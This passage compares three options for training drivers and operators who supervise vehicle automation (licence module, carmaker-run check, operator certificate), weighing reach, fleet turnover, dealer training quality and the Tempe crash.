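| | Licence module | Maker-run check | Operator certificate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
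| People it reaches | New drivers | Anyone who uses the system in a car with the check | Safety operators and remote operators |
| Suitable content | Levels of automation, responsibility, limits of attention | This car's controls, limits and updates | Supervised practice, including unfamiliar cases |
| Who judges the result | Licensing authority | The maker, unless an authority audits it | An independent examiner |
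| Main weakness | Slow to reach existing drivers | Easy to pass and forget | Leaves out private drivers |

The licence module would be the simplest to introduce. It could use the general items from Casner and Hutchins's list, and examiners already support teaching common assistance systems. Theory questions alone would not show whether a driver notices fog or a system failure that gives no warning. Examiners would learn more from a practical module, but every test centre would need a suitable car or a simulator.

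A check run by the carmaker could reach people who would never sign up for a course. According to Safe Home Alabama's *Driving with Partial Driving Automation Systems*, earlier research found that formal instruction improves drivers' understanding, but that most drivers neither seek nor receive it and learn by trial and error. A car could keep the system off until its driver had completed a lesson. It could also recognise a new driver and repeat part of the lesson after an update.

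The check would take years to reach most cars if makers fitted it only to new ones. If all cars last equally long and sales are steady, an average age of 11 years means that each car lasts 22 years. After five years, about 23 per cent of cars would have been sold with the check, whereas a change to the learner's test would reach 10 per cent of drivers. Makers could send the check to some older cars as a software update.

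The larger difficulty is the quality of dealers' training, which varies greatly according to research cited by Casner and Hutchins, although 52 per cent of drivers in an insurer's survey preferred to learn at the dealership. Carmakers also have an incentive to set an easy test, because a customer who fails it cannot use a feature she has paid for. An authority could set the questions itself and compare how drivers behave after different makers' lessons.

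A certificate for paid operators could build on existing guidance. AVSC (2019) published voluntary recommendations on how companies should select, train and supervise safety operators. FenderBender's *Safety Group Notes Need for Human Oversight with AVs* (2019) reports that the recommendations include at least three years' driving experience. A certificate would add an outside examiner and a common minimum. It would also have to require continued supervision, because the operator in the Tempe crash had passed her company's tests and a certificate would not have revealed that she was watching television.

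Paid operators avoid several of the obstacles that have delayed a standard for private drivers. There are far fewer of them, their employers can pay for the training, and an examiner can test them on the systems they use. The argument that a safe product should not need trained users is much weaker for them, because a company that employs a remote assistant has decided that its vehicles need human help. But a certificate for paid operators would not cover Level 2 drivers, who are most of the people supervising automation.
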